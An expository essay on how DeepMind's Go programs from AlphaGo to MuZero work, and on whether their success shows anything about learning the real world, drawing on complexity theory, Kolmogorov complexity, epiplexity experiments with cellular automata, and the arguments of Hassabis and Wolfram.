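# What Go-Playing Systems Show About the Real World

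## How Go systems work and what is claimed from them

Go is a two-player board game from China. Its rules fit on a page, and people have studied its play for thousands of years. Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, built four Go-playing programs (AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero). AlphaGo beat the best human players, and its successors learned the game with less and less help. Some researchers treat these programs as evidence about more than Go. They reason that the physical world may also rest on a few simple laws, so a program that masters a complicated game from its rules is a small-scale preview of programs that master complicated parts of reality. Others object that a board game leaves out most of what makes reality hard, including events and actions that nobody listed beforehand and goals that nobody can score. How much the programs can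 show about the real world depends on what they did, what help they had, and which conclusion someone draws from them.

### The rules of the game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. When a player captures a single stone, the opponent can sometimes recapture at once, and the two could repeat this forever. The ko rule therefore forbids a move that returns the board to its position before the opponent's last move, and many rule sets forbid a return to any earlier position. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring,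 each side then counts its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own stones enclose. White, who moves second, gets a fixed bonus called komi, and the higher total wins.

People usually end a game of Go well before the board is full and agree on which stones could not survive further play. Computers need a more literal way to score. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains that Go programs train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone still on the board, even one that any human would call dead. Go's score is unambiguous partly because someone rewrote the scoring rules so that a machine could compute it.

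### AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives a Go player about 250 legal moves per turn and a game about 150 turns, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Raising the number of moves to the power of the number of turns gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ lines of play in Go and 10¹²³ in chess, so no computer can try them all. A program can limit the depth of its search by stopping at some position and estimating who will win from there, and it can limit the breadth by considering only plausible moves. Chess programmers had long had workable formulas for judging a position, but Go programmers lacked them. AlphaGo used neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, that training tunes from examples. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability, and its value network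 estimates who will win.

The team first trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server. The network was right on 57.0% of positions held back from training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. The team also trained a much cruder policy that was right 24.2% of the time but took two microseconds per move instead of three milliseconds.

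The next stage was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding outcomes instead of showing it correct answers. A copy of the policy network produced its own training data by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, a method called self-play. After each game, the procedure made the winner's moves a little more likely and the loser's a little less likely. The resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. Without looking any moves ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

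The value network was trained last. The first attempt used positions from the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network memorised how those games had ended. Its squared error was 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the self-play network generate 30 million new games and took one position from each, which provided more independent data than the human games could. With this data, the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

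During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search, which chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and scoring where they lead. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest sum of its average score in earlier simulations and a bonus. The bonus is large for moves the policy network favours and shrinks with each visit. At the edge of the tree, the program scores the position with the value network and by letting the crude fast policy play the game to its end, then averages the two scores. It uses the result to update the average score of every move on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the simulations visited most.

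In AlphaGo's search, the network trained to imitate human moves worked better than the stronger network trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans consider a wider variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning focuses on the single best one. AlphaGo therefore used a network trained on human games during play, as well as to start its training.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and, in October 2015, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in Seoul.

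### AlphaGo Zero, and why search improves the network

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, hand-designed descriptions of the board or fast playouts. The motive went beyond Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017) noted in the company's announcement that human expertise on some problems is too costly or unreliable, or does not exist.

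AlphaGo Zero has one network, which starts from random weights. It takes the stones on the board and the recent history as input and returns both a set of move probabilities, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*. The program plays itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. Each search leaves a visit count for every move, and the program turns these counts into a second set of probabilities, *π*. At the end of the game the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce the quantity

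(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third penalises large weights to discourage memorising. The updated network guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats.

The scheme works only if *π* is a better answer than *p*. The network computes *p* in one pass over the position. The search goes on to the positions that follow, evaluates those, and shifts its visits toward the moves that hold up. It picks the move with the largest value of

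Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where *Q(a)* is the average score found so far after move *a*, *P(a)* is the network's probability for it, *N(a)* counts the visits to it and *N* counts all visits. The constant *c*, unrelated to the one in the training formula, sets how much the search explores. Take an invented position with two legal moves. The network gives move A 70% and move B 30%, but the positions after A prove to be worth −0.2 on average and those after B +0.4. With *c* at 1.25 and 800 simulations, the formula sends about 40 simulations through A and 760 through B. The network's 70 to 30 has become 5 to 95 the other way, and training pulls the network toward the corrected figures. The next time a similar position arises, the network favours B at once and the search can spend its simulations further down the tree.

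AlphaGo Zero's finished network plays much better with search than without it. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, the network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used search. The version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui rated 3,144 with its own search, so AlphaGo Zero's network had learned enough from its searches to come close to that level without looking ahead.

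This also eases a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. A program that learns only that it won must work out which of its moves deserved the credit, and the 2016 training reinforced all of the winner's moves equally. Search provides a separate target for each move. Silver and colleagues claim only that search usually selects much stronger moves. This is safer than the claim in the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that the searched move is strictly better every time, since a search that relies on bad value estimates can go wrong. The game's result *z* keeps the network and search from endlessly confirming each other's errors, because it comes from the rules and not from the network's estimates.

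The method therefore relies on a simulator and a checkable reward. A simulator is a program that returns the next state of an environment for any action. For Go, it is exact and takes almost no compute to run. A checkable reward is a score that a program can compute reliably.

AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version by 100 games to none, using four of Google's specialised chips against 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program of the same design that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. As a control, the team trained an identical network on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within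 the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

The "Zero" in the name means that the program learned from no human games, not that it started with no knowledge. Silver and colleagues list what it still received: the full rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to the 19 by 19 grid, and the fact that a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original.

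### AlphaZero and MuZero

Go suits the convolutional networks in these programs, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that the rules of Go are also the same at every point and concern neighbouring points, that each move just places a stone, and that somebody always wins. Chess has none of these properties. Pawns advance in one direction only, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and many games are drawn.

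AlphaZero removed the parts that depended on Go. It did not use symmetry, it estimated an expected result to allow for draws, and it kept the same settings for every game except for the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reported the final results of matches against the leading program in each game. In chess, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and 61% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero in Go. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 60,000, so AlphaZero's advantage lay in which positions it examined. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program can be both general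 and strong.

"General" has a narrow meaning there. The team trained a separate instance from random weights for each game, and the instance that plays chess cannot play Go. All three games also let both players see the whole board, involve no chance, and can be simulated exactly. Training used thousands of Google's chips to run self-play, and that much experience is available only where it is easy to generate.

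Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) observed in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that planning programs of this kind could not be used directly in fields such as robotics and industrial control because they depended on known rules. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves at each point of the tree, and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaces this simulator with a model that the network learns, and uses it for all three tasks. One part of the network converts the observed board into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second part takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third computes move probabilities and a value from any hidden state. The network is trained only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities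 correctly over five steps, so the hidden state does not have to resemble a Go board.

In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero with a smaller network. Its learned model worked as well as a perfect simulator in searches of up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those in training. The team then trained it on 57 Atari video games, where its median score was 2,041% of the human testers' level, against 1,920% for the best earlier program. Search helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores stopped rising at around 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this was because the learned model was less accurate than in Go. Search can look ahead only as far as its model is reliable, which matters in any environment where nobody can write down the rules and the model must be learned.

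MuZero looked ahead without using the game's rules but still relied on them elsewhere. It played its training games under the real rules, which determined the winner and which moves were legal in the position on the board. The training process kept the latest million board games in memory. MuZero's model was also deterministic. Schrittwieser and colleagues left environments with chance events to future work and did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

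### Games as models of the world

The idea that a board game can represent the world is much older than Go programs. In an 1868 lecture, *A Liberal Education; and Where to Find It*, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley compared the world to a chessboard, with the phenomena of the universe as the pieces and the laws of nature as the rules. The opponent is hidden, plays fair and never overlooks a mistake. The player must learn the rules while playing or lose. In this respect, the player is more like MuZero than AlphaGo, whose programmers gave it the rules.

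John Holland, the computer scientist who developed genetic algorithms, used board games as a research tool in *Emergence* (1998). They interested him because a few rules generate more than anyone can foresee, and players still find new patterns after centuries of study. He developed a general scheme, "constrained generating procedures", to describe games, neural networks and cellular automata (grids of cells that update step by step under one fixed local rule) in the same terms. If a page of rules can produce the variety of Go, the variety of nature does not prove that its laws are complicated. Holland's argument is about where complexity can come from, and it does not settle whether a program that can handle Go could also handle nature.

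In March 2026, around the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, explained the choice of game on a podcast. He said Go had seemed the perfect challenge because such simple rules lead to such complex play. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* quotes the remark. Around the same time, Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, drew a broader conclusion in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). He wrote that AlphaGo, by finding its way through Go's enormous search space, demonstrated that AI could help people understand the complexities of the physical world. He named AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, among the results that followed.

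The argument infers from the size of one search space that others are tractable, but size is weak evidence for this. AlphaGo needed an exact simulator and a score that a program could compute, and a count of possible positions does not show whether another problem has either. Hassabis also slightly overstates the record when he writes that AlphaZero mastered any two-player game of perfect information, since the published tests cover three. He is more reserved elsewhere in the same essay, where he calls DeepMind's scientific models highly specialised. He also thinks that true invention would mean devising a game as deep as Go, which is much more than finding a new strategy within it.

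John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a more modest reason to study games. He liked to quote the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists learned much of what they know about heredity from this fruit fly. They chose it because it is cheap and breeds fast, and few of them cared about flies for their own sake. On this view, a game is worth studying if a mechanism found in it also operates elsewhere, even if the game doesn't resemble the world. Researchers have to check case by case whether the mechanism does operate elsewhere.

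In "AI as Sport", a 1997 review for *Science*, McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. Tournaments reward strength, and a team can gain strength from hardware and from tricks that work only in chess. This criticism applies only partly to the DeepMind series, because each successor to AlphaGo removed something and measured the effect, which shows what a result depends on. But each win also took a large amount of computing, so some of the criticism still holds.

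### Four separate questions

People who say that Go "shows" something about the world may be making any of four claims, and one can be true while the others are false.

People who draw lessons about the world from Go systems may mean that Go's complexity is of the same kind as the world's. Both may arise from simple rules. But most of life takes place in an open environment, where the possible events, the available actions and the measure of success are not fully listed in advance. Deciding whether the two kinds of complexity are the same requires theory and a comparison of how Go and the world are structured, and match results have no bearing on it.

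People who claim that Go systems matter beyond Go may mean that the methods transfer: a training or search technique developed on games works on another problem after training afresh there. AlphaZero's chess is an example, though chess is similar to Go. Silver and colleagues gave an example less like Go in 2016, noting that Monte Carlo tree search had led to advances in planning and scheduling after its success in Go. Methods could transfer widely even if the world is quite unlike Go, provided that someone can supply a usable simulator and score for each new problem.

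A stronger claim is that skill transfers, meaning that training a system on one task makes it better at a different one. AlphaZero's victories are not evidence for or against transfer, because its team started training from random weights for each game. Testing for transfer requires training a system on a game and then measuring the same system on a different task.

The remaining claim is that forecasts for other fields underestimate the pace of progress. It is based on AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, which many people had thought was at least a decade away. The claim could be true even if nothing transfers from Go, for instance if the same growth in computing power drives progress on unrelated problems. But if each new field takes years of work to supply what was already available in Go, the inference could fail even though the methods transfer perfectly well.

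## What theory says about complexity that comes from simple rules

People who compare Go with the world often start from the number of possible positions on the board. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷², arrangements. Roughly 1.2% of these are legal. *John Tromp*, a chess-programming wiki's entry on the computer scientist, gives the number of legal positions as about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ and dates the exact 171-digit figure to 20 January 2016. Hassabis pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), that Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe.

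In *Number of Go positions computed at last*, Tromp (2016) announced the exact count. The count gives very little clue to how hard Go is to solve, because a game can have far more positions than Go and still be easy to solve.

### Position counts and difficulty

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 100 heaps of up to 1,000 counters each, there are 1,001¹⁰⁰ positions, or about 10³⁰⁰. Hassabis quotes the same figure for the possible shapes of a typical protein.

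A player can nevertheless find the best move in Nim with a pencil. The player writes each heap size in binary and takes the exclusive-or of the sizes by writing 1 under each column with an odd number of 1s and 0 under the others. If the result is all zeros, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, the right move is one that makes it all zeros. Heaps of 2, 5 and 6 are 010, 101 and 110, and their exclusive-or is 001. Taking one counter from the heap of 5 leaves 010, 100 and 110, which gives 000. The opponent must then change one heap, which makes some column odd again, and the first player can always restore the zeros. The empty table also gives 000, so the first player takes the last counter. For 100 heaps, the calculation takes about a thousand elementary steps. Bachmutsky makes the same comparison in *Complexity of Large Variants* and notes that chess and checkers have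 no such simple winning rule.

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the work of solving it grows with its size. In 1983, J. M. Robson proved in *The Complexity of Go* that Go on an *n* by *n* board is EXPTIME-complete (cited in Wolfe, *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*). EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, where *p(n)* is some polynomial in the size of the problem. "Complete" means that deciding who wins a given Go position is in this class and is as hard as any problem in it, because a fast procedure can turn any of those problems into a Go position whose winner gives the answer. Some problems in the class provably need more than polynomial time, so no polynomial-time program can determine the winner of every position on every size of board. The proof does not depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP, the conjecture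 that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

Robson's theorem is about boards of growing size and gives no figure for the standard 19 by 19 board. That board has a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could store the right answer for each. The theorem is also about the hardest positions, which ordinary games may never reach, and about perfect play, which AlphaGo did not need to beat people. Robson assumed the basic ko rule, which Japanese rules use. Neither half of his proof works under the stricter version in the Tromp-Taylor rules, which forbids a return to any earlier position, and the exact difficulty of the game under that version is an open problem.

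Related proofs show where some of the difficulty comes from. Lichtenstein and Sipser, in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*, turned logical formulas into Go positions to prove that Go is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Wolfe proved the same for endgames in which the board has split into separate local areas. Each area is simple enough to analyse alone, and the difficulty lies in combining them. He also credits Crâşmaru and Tromp with a proof that ladders, the capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero learned late, are PSPACE-complete. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing games with algorithms*, survey games with short rules, including some with hardness results like these and others with fast methods of ideal play.

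### Kolmogorov complexity and the knowledge in AlphaZero

Kolmogorov complexity is relevant to the question of where a trained Go program's knowledge comes from. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

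By this measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take this as one of their starting puzzles. A few hundred bytes are enough to write down the rules of chess, and AlphaZero's training algorithm is also a short program, but running it produces a network with tens of millions of parameters. Writing *K* for Kolmogorov complexity, a standard theorem states that for any procedure *f* and input *x*,

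K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where *c* is a fixed constant. Let *x* be the rules of the game together with the seed of the random-number generator, and let *f* be the training procedure. The finished network then contains hardly more information than the rules, the seed and the training code. Shannon entropy, the older measure of information, gives a similar answer, since a deterministic procedure cannot increase the entropy of its input.

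The perfect strategy for Go also contains little information. A short program can find the best move in any position by following every continuation to the end of the game and working backwards, although no computer could finish running it. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time, so it is almost the same for the rules of Go as for complete knowledge of the game.

### Information for an observer with limited computing power

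Finzi and colleagues respond by measuring information relative to an observer with a fixed computing budget. They consider a source of data *X* and all programs *P* that, within *T* steps, can both generate such data and give the probability of any particular dataset. From these they select the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to record the data after using the program's predictions. If *P\** is the program with the smallest total, its length is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), the amount of structure that an observer with this budget can learn. The second term for *P\** is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), the part that remains unpredictable to that observer.

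Suppose the data are 10,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A 40-bit program that models the coin as fair leaves 10,000 bits to record, for a total of 10,040. A 60-bit program that models the bias leaves about 4,690, for a total of about 4,750. The second total is smaller, so the epiplexity is 60 bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 4,690. Extra program length counts as structure only if it reduces the remaining bits by more than it adds to the program.

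The computing budget matters most for data that look random but come from a short program. A secure pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin flips. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed and discover the pattern. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer, the output has almost as much time-bounded entropy as true coin flips and almost no epiplexity. A deterministic program has thus created unpredictability, though only for observers with limited resources. (Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.)

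Computation can create structure in a similar way, which is how Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero. The exact program for perfect play is short but far too slow. A player with limited computing power does better with a long program full of facts about which patterns tend to win, such as AlphaZero's network. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as an interpretation and did not measure the epiplexity of an AlphaZero network. Their theorems also guarantee much less structure than such a network appears to contain. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, they prove that some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which guarantees only very slow growth.

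How much a learner still has to learn once it has the rules depends on what it has to work out. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, warns that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. AlphaZero had the equivalent code for Go, its rules, and still had a great deal to learn. Running a market simulator once reproduces a path, and running Go's rules once gives the next position with equally little computation. But finding the best move requires running the rules over an enormous number of continuations, so they don't provide a usable shortcut for that task.

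### Measurements on cellular automata

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data and estimate how much information ends up in the weights. Their simpler estimate adds up, over training, how far the prediction error is above its final value. The total is low for random data, where the error never falls, and for trivial data, where it falls at once. It is high when the error falls steadily over a long period. A more rigorous method trains a second network to follow the first and counts the bits needed to guide it. The simpler estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly. Both depend on the choice of network and training procedure, so they only approximate the quantity in the definition.

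Finzi and colleagues tried this on elementary cellular automata, which are among the simplest rule systems that anyone studies. Each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, all cells update at once, and a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can take eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. As Pita (2026), in *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata*, explains, researchers name each rule by reading its eight outputs as a binary number. Rule 54 is 00110110 in binary, which gives this table:

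| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a row of 0s with a single 1, the cell to the left of the 1 has the neighborhood 001 and becomes 1. The 1 itself has 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right has 100 and becomes 1. Every other cell has 000 and stays 0, so after one step the row contains 111. In the next step, the cells just left and right of this block have 001 and 100, and both become 1. The three cells in the block have 011, 111 and 110, and all become 0. After two steps, the row contains 10001. From a random start, the same table produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide.

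In the experiment, networks of the type used in language models received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The team measured the information in 100 million tokens of these outputs for rules 15, 30 and 54.

Rule 15 gave almost no epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy. Its table makes each cell the opposite of its left neighbour, so every step shifts the row one place to the right and inverts it. If the ends of the row are joined in a ring, as is usual, 48 steps give the original row moved 48 places, because the inversions cancel. The networks learned this quickly. Rule 30 gave the maximum time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity, because the networks made no progress. Rule 54 gave moderate time-bounded entropy and high epiplexity, and the prediction error kept falling slowly as training continued.

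The three rules are equally long and take the same amount of work to run, yet one produced something trivial, one produced apparent noise, and one produced structure worth studying at length. Three rules out of 256 are a small sample, and a result of "no structure" means only that these networks found none within their budget. Pita describes a case where looking harder revealed structure. Rules 18 and 30 both produce rows that appear random, but researchers found that rule 18 forms large regions in which every other cell is 0, with boundaries that wander like particles. Nobody has found comparable order in rule 30 after decades of trying.

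Another experiment with rule 54 shows why an observer with less compute may need to learn more. Some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little compute, the direct predictors did better, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased, probably because they learned more about the travelling patterns and their collisions. Above a certain amount of compute, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped. These networks had enough compute to apply the short rule, so they no longer needed to learn the patterns it produces. Similarly, an observer able to play out every game of Go would not need to learn about good shape or strong openings, but no computer will ever have enough compute for that.

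### Text, chess and images

The team also compared three kinds of data from outside the laboratory: text from the web, chess games from the website Lichess, and small photograph-like images from a dataset called CIFAR-5M. The networks had up to 160 million parameters and were limited to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess, then images. Images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Structure made up a tiny share of the total information even in text.

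The ranking depends partly on how the data are presented to the network, which received the images as a sequence of greyscale pixels. Finzi and colleagues also made rougher estimates for a trillion tokens of data, using published formulas for how prediction error falls with network size and training data. Language again had higher epiplexity than images, but the epiplexity of images rose considerably when a preprocessing step replaced pixels with codes for larger visual features.

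These measurements support the idea that a board game can contain a lot to learn. They do not show that what a network learns from it is useful elsewhere, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content. Their transfer test with these game records covered only chess. The records also came from human players, so the structure in them reflects people's habits as well as the consequences of the rules.

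### The argument from simple physics

Short rules do not guarantee that a system can be learned, which undermines a common argument for treating Go as a small-scale preview of reality. The argument is that the laws of physics are short too, so programs should be able to learn the world much as they learned the game. But among the automata, the networks did not learn rule 30 as well as rule 54, though both rules are short. A secure pseudorandom generator is an even clearer counterexample, since it is a short program designed so that nobody could learn to predict its output. Nim fails as a model for a different reason. It has short rules and a vast number of positions, but there is hardly anything in it to learn. Go's short rules cannot by themselves explain why programs could master it, so the shortness of physical laws is not enough to predict success with the physical world.

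Knowing those laws may not help a learner much either. Finzi and colleagues accept that a short program simulating basic physics might, in principle, reproduce natural data, but they expect it to need so much computation that no physically possible observer would ever run it. They conclude that, for practical purposes, natural data have high epiplexity, and learners have to discover patterns at the level of animals, weather or sentences. They cite the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that even if a complex object's behaviour follows from its parts, knowing the parts may not be enough to predict the whole.

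Physical systems can also combine learnable and unlearnable behaviour. The Lorenz equations, a three-variable model first used as a simplified description of convection in the atmosphere, are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues trained a network to predict the state at a much later time, when any error in the starting state would have grown by a factor of about e³⁰, or 10¹³. They gave the network the starting values to ten bits of precision, but it did about as well without them. It did learn the overall distribution of later states, which forms a butterfly shape.

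Part of the argument from physics still holds, because Go and rule 54 both prove that simple rules can produce structure that a limited learner can find and use. Some natural systems clearly have such structure too, or science would not have made so much progress. Researchers have to study particular systems to find out which ones have it, and how much.

### Hassabis's conjecture and computational irreducibility

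Hassabis made a much stronger claim in his Nobel lecture. He conjectured that any pattern that nature can generate or contain "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer, not a quantum one. He reasoned that a system can use enormous computation in advance to learn a model, then use the model to search quickly through possibilities too numerous to list. He gave AlphaGo and the protein program AlphaFold as examples.

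In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis observes that most things in nature have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time, such as the behaviour of cells, the shape of mountains and the orbits of planets. He takes this stability as a sign of an underlying process that a neural network could learn. Proteins give him a more specific reason. A protein folds within milliseconds, too fast to try all 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, so something in the physics must guide the folding, and a learning system might discover what it is.

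The argument from proteins is good evidence about proteins, but it does not extend to everything that nature does quickly. Rule 30 also computes its own future at once, just by running, and nobody has found a shortcut that would let an observer predict it sooner. Survival is also a weak guarantee of predictability, since a mountain range can last for millions of years while the details of the next landslide remain unpredictable.

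Hassabis himself puts limits on the idea. He suspects that P is not equal to NP and that some problems will stay out of practical reach without something like a quantum computer. He also says only that "maybe" most natural systems are learnable in the limit, which is a weaker claim than the lecture's "any pattern." When choosing problems, he looks for a huge space of combinations, a clear objective, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator. The clear objective would be the hardest of these conditions to meet across nature, since systems such as cells and storms have no built-in score.

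His statement that AlphaGo answers highly complex questions approximately optimally in polynomial time also needs qualification. Polynomial time describes how work grows as a problem gets bigger, but AlphaGo played on only one size of board. Nobody knows how close its moves are to optimal, because 19 by 19 Go is unsolved. AlphaGo's success shows that positions in real games contain regularities that a network can exploit, even though Robson's theorem rules out a fast exact method for all positions on all boards.

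Wolfram, the physicist and software designer who began the systematic study of elementary cellular automata, argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that there is a limit to what any such method can do. His argument is general and was not written as a reply to Hassabis. He treats every natural process as a computation, so predicting a process faster than it happens requires a computation that reaches the same result in fewer steps. Wolfram holds that most complicated processes are already as sophisticated as any computation an observer could use to predict them. If so, there is no general way to skip ahead, and the only way to learn the outcome is to run every step. He calls this computational irreducibility.

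In his view, science is possible because even irreducible systems contain "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that someone can predict with limited effort. He tested whether a neural network would find them in a cellular automaton. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters and was trained on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. Given the first half of an automaton's history, it had to produce the rest. It was usually right when the behaviour was simple, but when the behaviour was complicated, its output often looked roughly right but had the wrong details, and small early mistakes made everything after them worse.

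The experiment is consistent with Wolfram's argument but supports it only weakly. It tested one fairly small network on one automaton, and the network was still improving in occasional sudden jumps, so Wolfram could not rule out further discoveries. The principle behind the argument is not a theorem. Even for rule 30, researchers have not proved that no shortcuts exist. Rule 30 has resisted analysis so far, which makes irreducibility a reasonable guess in that case but doesn't show how common irreducibility is in nature.

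Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a "pattern". If a pattern is any regularity that a learner can find, the conjecture is almost true by definition, and Wolfram could accept it, since his pockets of reducibility are regularities of this kind. If patterns include the exact future state of any natural system, chaos and irreducibility both count heavily against the conjecture. Between these readings, the useful question is how many of the things people want to predict or control fall inside the pockets. Go is favourable because a player only needs better moves than the opponent's, so an imprecise judgement of a position can still win the game. An imprecise forecast of an automaton, by contrast, soon becomes worthless.

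### Facts that the rules do not determine

Everything about Go follows from its rules, and this is its most important difference from the world, however hard either is to compute. Nobody knows whether Black or White wins under perfect play with the usual komi, but the rules determine the answer, and a large enough computation would find it without any information from outside the game. A Go program can therefore learn by computing instead of observing, as AlphaGo Zero did.

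The laws of physics alone do not determine where a river flows, what a word means in Portuguese, or which bacteria live in a particular patient. These facts also depend on how things started and what has happened since. If quantum events are random, as most physicists think, even a complete description of the starting state would not determine all of them. Without information about the actual world to start from, a perfect simulator of physics would generate worlds that could have existed, with no indication of which one is ours.

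A very short program can print every 1,000-digit number in turn, but information theory shows that picking out one of them takes about 3,300 bits, as much as writing it down. Similarly, a short theory that covers every possible world can leave out most of the information about ours, which lies in the details of its history, and more computing power does not reduce the amount of information needed.

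An experiment by Finzi and colleagues is a small example of this. They trained a network to predict the result of running rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, with up to five cells of the starting row left out of its input. The training needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. At the end, the remaining uncertainty was one bit for each hidden cell. The network's predictions reflected everything that followed from the rule and the visible cells, and the rest depended on information missing from its input.

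The rules of Go determine which moves win, but even game records contain some facts that don't follow from the rules, such as which openings were fashionable in Seoul. This may be why AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting professionals' moves than the weaker network trained on human games.

Many scientific problems involve both facts that follow from known rules and facts that have to be observed. On the standard hypothesis, a protein's sequence of amino acids and the laws of physics together determine its shape. The calculation is so demanding that AlphaFold's designers trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over decades. Better computing could conceivably replace some of those measurements, but biologists would still have to read the sequences themselves, because evolution might have produced different ones.

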